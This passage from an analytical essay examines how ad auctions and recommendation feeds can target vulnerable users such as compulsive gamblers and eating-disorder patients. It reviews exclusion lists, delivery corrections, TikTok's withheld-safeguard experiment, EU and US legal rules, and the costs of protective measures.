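An exclusion list protects only people whom the company has recognized as vulnerable and Facebook can match. Suppose a company has 1,000 compulsive gamblers among its customers, recognizes 40% of them, and Facebook matches 70% of those. The list protects 280 people and misses 720. Sky Betting and Gaming never rated RTM's risk high enough in its checks to stop marketing to him, so a list based on those checks would probably have missed him too.

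The list also covers only one company's ads. If the casino in the earlier auction excludes a compulsive gambler, a second casino that bids $15 per deposit still beats the shoe ad, because the slot is worth $0.15 to the casino and $0.05 to the shoe company. A list shared by all betting companies would prevent this, but it would put many more people's gambling problems in one file. Even a single company's list is risky, because companies use the same tool to reach their best customers. If staff confused the two kinds of list, casino ads would go to the people the company meant to protect. Facebook advises companies to name their lists clearly to avoid such mix-ups.

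### Steering delivery back towards the eligible audience

While an ad runs, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people it has reached with the people who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. According to *Into the Unknown*, the system covers ads for housing, jobs and credit, and other advertisers can opt in. Imana and colleagues found that it reduces the imbalance but raises costs considerably. They got better results by splitting a campaign into several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group.

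The casino auction shows why correcting delivery is expensive. Suppose that 2% of users are compulsive gamblers and that the winner of an auction pays $0.05, just enough to beat the shoe ad. Without a correction, the casino reaches only compulsive gamblers, 1% of whom deposit, so each deposit costs $5. If 98% of its ads had to go to typical users, the average deposit rate would fall to 0.118% and the cost per deposit would rise to about $42. A casino that values a deposit at $20 would stop advertising. That would protect the gamblers, but a maker of trail shoes would face the same problem if its ads had to reach runners and everyone else in proportion to their numbers.

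A budget split gives the advertiser more control, but it relies on the platform's labels. *Into the Unknown* tested one with a US state agency advertising a website for small business owners on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group alone. The researchers therefore alternated two pairs of campaigns. One pair targeted women separately from men plus unknown users, and the other targeted men separately from women plus unknown users. The table gives men's share of ad views among users labeled male or female.

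| Campaign's goal | One campaign for everyone | Split campaigns that included unknown users | Split campaigns without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

The campaigns that included unknown users barely changed the balance. The original figures fall within their margins of error, about 1.5 points either way, so they may have had no effect. Leaving out unknown users had a larger effect, but it overshot in the conversions campaign and kept the ad from people who may be poorer than average. Every split campaign also cost more per view than the original. The comparison is also weakened because the original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones in January and February 2025, when different people may have been searching.

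Neither method transfers easily to illness or addiction. Meta and Google have estimates of users' gender, but a system that balanced casino ads by gambling disorder would need at least a rough estimate of who has the disorder. Equal delivery is also the wrong goal for a harmful ad. If compulsive gamblers saw only their proportional share of casino ads, each ad could still hurt them more than it hurts other people.

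### Limiting repetition

TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing series of similar videos. These models require labels for videos, not people. Isola notes that TikTok does not say in its 2025 risk report how much repetition the models allow, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

A limit on how much of a feed can cover one theme works best for people whose feeds are the most extreme. Suppose TikTok allowed no more than one video in ten on any one sensitive theme. In the University of Melbourne's study, about one in 150 of the videos patients received promoted eating disorders. Unless those videos came in clusters, the limit would never have applied to a patient with an average feed. For one patient, they made up a fifth of the feed, and the limit would have halved them. Even then, a feed could rotate among dieting, loneliness and sadness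 without exceeding the limit on any one.

### Giving less weight to viewing time

The European Commission wants TikTok to go further and rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. In the earlier example, the share of dieting videos in a patient's feed grew about fourfold in 15 days because she watched them 10% longer than other videos. If TikTok halved its response to the extra viewing time, the share would only double. If TikTok ignored viewing time, her longer viewing would not increase the share.

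The same arithmetic shows how viewing time can cancel a user's choice. Suppose the patient taps "not interested" and the share of dieting videos falls by half. If she still watches the rest 10% longer, the share returns to its old level in just over a week.

A model could still relearn much of the pattern from other signals, because people who linger on dieting videos may also like them slightly more often, search for them or replay them. Stated preferences can also be a symptom, as when a woman in the worst phase of an eating disorder sincerely asks for more fasting videos. Giving priority to explicit choices mainly helps people who regret what they watch, such as the interviewees who kept watching videos they knew were bad for them.

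### Buttons that ask for less

Castleman and Korolova tested whether Facebook users can protect themselves by marking an ad topic "See less". Facebook promises that users who do this will get fewer ads on the topic and that advertisers can't target them by an interest in it. The researchers recruited 110 parents of young children and 91 people who had dieted and were interested in fitness. In early 2024, they asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark "See less", the parents for parenting ads and the others for weight-control ads. Participants shared eight ads from their feeds beforehand and seven in each of two later rounds, about a week apart.

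| Share of ads related to the topic | Before | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no action | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 19.1% |

Weight-control ads increased in both groups, at least partly because the researchers had asked participants who saw no such ads to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers and Noom. The researchers wanted to imitate someone who keeps visiting such sites after asking for fewer ads.

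Castleman and Korolova conclude that the "See less" button is ineffective, because neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Weight-control ads rose by 7.6 points among people who had used the button and by 13.2 points among the others, so it may have prevented some of the increase. Only 28 people used it for weight control, and each shared at most 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study does show that the button falls well short of letting people opt out.

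The "See less" button also seemed to work least well for some of the people most likely to need it. Among participants who used it for parenting, related ads rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45 but fell from 19% to 4% for everyone else. The evidence is only suggestive after a correction for multiple tests, and the researchers found no such difference for weight control.

The researchers say that blocking an interest label can fail because the delivery system doesn't need the label to target ads. Most of the related ads in the last round came with an explanation that listed only general facts such as age and country, which gave users nothing they could change. If an advertiser leaves an ad open to everyone and the platform predicts that a recovering patient will respond, blocking the label "dieting" may not stop the ad from reaching that patient.

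Newer evidence about TikTok is consistent with this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that European officials said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. Isola adds that TikTok's risk report evaluates these tools by how many people use them, not by their effects.

### TikTok's experiment on 15 million users

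A TikTok experiment could show how well a limit on repetition works. In 2021, the company changed its algorithm to break up streams of harmful content, but withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. The details come from a confidential company document, written in March 2023 and now under court seal, that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people use the app.

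The document, quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), describes the choice as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people who used the app each day. In December 2021, TikTok had announced that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar videos, but it did not disclose that it was withholding the change from a control group, according to a letter from two US senators published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026).

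The control group included minors. One was a 16-year-old boy from New York State, whose account was randomly assigned to the group on January 25, 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, while almost 10% broke the rules. The document states that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design". It recommends keeping future control groups below 1% of users and limiting such tests to seven days.

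TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. In 2023, it told Congress that it did not believe use of the platform had caused suicides. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common in the industry, but that this control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* finds it odd that TikTok gave the new feature to 90% of users, because companies usually try a feature on a few people first. The split suggests that TikTok already expected the feature to work. This makes the test harder to defend, because companies usually keep a control group when they are unsure whether a change helps.

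### What the randomization could reveal

Because the safeguard was assigned at random, TikTok could measure its effect by comparing how many sad or self-harm videos each group received. It could make the same comparison separately for people whose feeds already contained many of these videos before the test. The results would be strong evidence for or against the attribution claim, at least for the part of the ranking that the safeguard changed. They would not test discovery, because the experiment left TikTok's other signals in place for everyone.

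Comparing engagement would also help test the exploitation claim. If people with signs of distress used TikTok more without the safeguard, and other people did not, TikTok would be gaining extra use from their distress through repetition. Showing that they ended up worse off would require another measure, such as a survey or linked health records.

A group this large would help detect rare harms. Suppose a serious harm affects one user in 10,000 each year. If 15 million people went without the safeguard for a year, about 1,500 of them would be affected, and comparing the group with the other 135 million users could reliably detect an increase of about 8% in the rate of harm. If only 1% of users went without it, the smallest increase the comparison could reliably detect would be about 23%. Over seven days, there would be about three cases in a group that small.

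Measuring engagement takes far fewer people than measuring rare harm. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a group of 1% of users is enough to detect a change of about a tenth of a percentage point. TikTok therefore didn't need 15 million people for the purpose it recorded. The smaller, shorter tests recommended in its document would expose fewer people to risk but be nearly useless for measuring rare harm. A company that wanted to learn about harm could limit the control group to consenting adults, follow them closely, and stop the test as soon as the results were clear.

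Nobody can tell from the boy's feed alone what he would have seen with the safeguard on, and TikTok's review does not establish how the videos affected him. The published accounts do not compare the groups. In August 2026, the senators asked TikTok to provide the complete results by September 1, including how far the safeguard reduced exposure to harmful content. No results appear to be public.

### What the law requires someone to prove

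In the EU, the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, and the Digital Services Act could both apply to emergent targeting. In the United States, people who say they were harmed have mainly sued for negligence. None of the main rules requires proof that a company intended harm.

| Rule | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | An AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
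| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | A platform used profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data, to show someone an ad |
| Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) | A platform used profiling to show an ad to someone it was reasonably certain was a minor |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A very large platform failed to assess a systemic risk properly or to reduce it effectively |
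| Negligence in the Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube | A company was careless in designing or running its service, and this was a substantial factor in one person's harm |

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that distort behaviour as their "objective, or the effect", so a company could break it through targeting it did not intend. The Act's preamble confirms that nobody has to prove an intention to cause significant harm.

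The other conditions are harder to meet. A severe gambling or eating disorder might count as a disability, but two weeks of distress after a breakup probably would not, although a ranking system could exploit it just as well. The system must also distort the person's behaviour. If a gambler would have deposited the same amount without the ad, his behaviour has not changed, however precisely the auction selected him. The experiment described earlier, which randomly withholds casino ads from people with and without a disorder, would supply most of the missing proof. It seems unnecessary to prove that the system discovered the weakness, because it can exploit one by repeating what the person last clicked on. The preamble also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and platforms would certainly cite this.

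The Digital Services Act's ban on ads based on sensitive data has a different gap. It clearly covers an advertiser's list of people with depression, but it is less certain to cover an embedding that partly encodes depression. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a trait only indirectly, which favours a broad reading. But a regulator would have to show that the platform's model used that information to choose the ad. The ban also applies only to ads, so it does not affect a feed full of fasting videos. The ban on profiled ads for minors avoids the problem of hidden traits by prohibiting all profiling for ads, but it does not protect vulnerable adults.

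The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. That version protects only people who choose it and keep using it.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The most direct legal challenge to a feed so far rests on the duty to manage systemic risk. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever users interact with, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image, which can especially harm vulnerable adults and minors.

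Martin reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" posts, because they were concerned about repetition. Officials said they had enough evidence without seeing the exact algorithm. They also keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results.

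The Commission can rely partly on weaknesses in TikTok's own risk report, and does not have to prove that TikTok detects illness or that its feed harmed a particular person. Isola points out that the report gives one set of ratings to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes repeated recommendations, dangerous challenges and long hours of use. The category's risk rating falls from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after TikTok's safeguards, but readers cannot tell how TikTok rated the risk from repeated recommendations alone.

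The most important finding for vulnerable users is that TikTok's algorithm puts viewing time above users' "choice to see less of certain content", according to the Commission's press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). If this is right, TikTok gives more weight to what a user watches than to what she has asked to see less of, even when she is watching because she can't look away.

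The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they misrepresent how its platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

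The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement to recommend content to children. Under a literal reading, a platform could comply by adding a small weight for stated interests to its formula and changing nothing else. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for clear, binding rules on design instead of such tinkering. A ban on using viewing time to recommend content would at least be easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risk, since a regulator could check whether the platform still uses it.

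### American verdicts on design

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing or running their platforms and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She was awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said the case reflected a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it does not consider a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

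The judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case concerned child predators and is less relevant to ranking.

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for its design without finding that an algorithm identified a vulnerable person, so the verdict is little evidence that one did. Other claims may never reach a jury. The parents of the boy in TikTok's control group sued for wrongful death in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The parents' appeal is pending.

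Settlements have changed some features directly. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to let teenagers there choose an unpersonalized feed (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). TikTok will also limit them to two hours a day and block use between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta had accepted roughly similar terms with nearly every state that summer. The time limits reduce how much harmful material a teenager can see in a day, even if the recommendations stay the same.

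The Kids Online Safety Act, which a U.S. Senate committee approved in August 2026, would give platforms a broader duty to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as depression and compulsive use in minors. In June, the House of Representatives passed its own bill, which omits this duty because of concerns about free speech.

### What protection costs

Any change to everyone's feed also affects people who were never at risk. For example, if a system stops using viewing time, it may get worse at finding woodworking videos for someone who never presses "like". If 2% of users are vulnerable and a change reduces everyone else's enjoyment by one unit, each vulnerable user has to gain 49 units to offset that loss. That is plausible when most people have a slightly duller evening and vulnerable users avoid a relapse, but much less so when the change makes the feed useless to most people.

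Platforms could reduce this drawback by changing the ranking only for certain topics, but they might then also remove helpful material. Patients in the Melbourne study received more than three times as many recovery videos as videos that promoted eating disorders. A rule that halved everything about eating disorders would remove about 70 recovery videos a month from the average patient's feed, along with about 20 harmful ones. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since half of the recovery posts that Griffiths and colleagues examined contained something that could reinforce an illness. But the British interviewees who saved supportive posts for difficult moments would notice the loss.

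To protect only vulnerable users, a platform would first have to find them, and most of the people it flagged would probably not be vulnerable, as with the illness predictor described earlier. These mistakes would matter little if the only result were a more varied feed, but the platform would also have a list of people it suspects of being ill or addicted. A court could demand that list, a hacker could steal it, and an advertising team might want to use it.

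Protecting minors raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a platform may have to check everyone's age to find them. The Alabama settlement calls for stronger age verification, but the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to work out who is a minor.

Rules about content avoid most of the problems of identifying vulnerable users. A platform could stop using viewing time to recommend dieting, gambling and self-harm posts to anyone, which would require labelling only the posts. The labels would often be wrong, but a mislabelled post wouldn't reveal anyone's diagnosis. Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts in its study of teenagers, so the company would have to build better ones.
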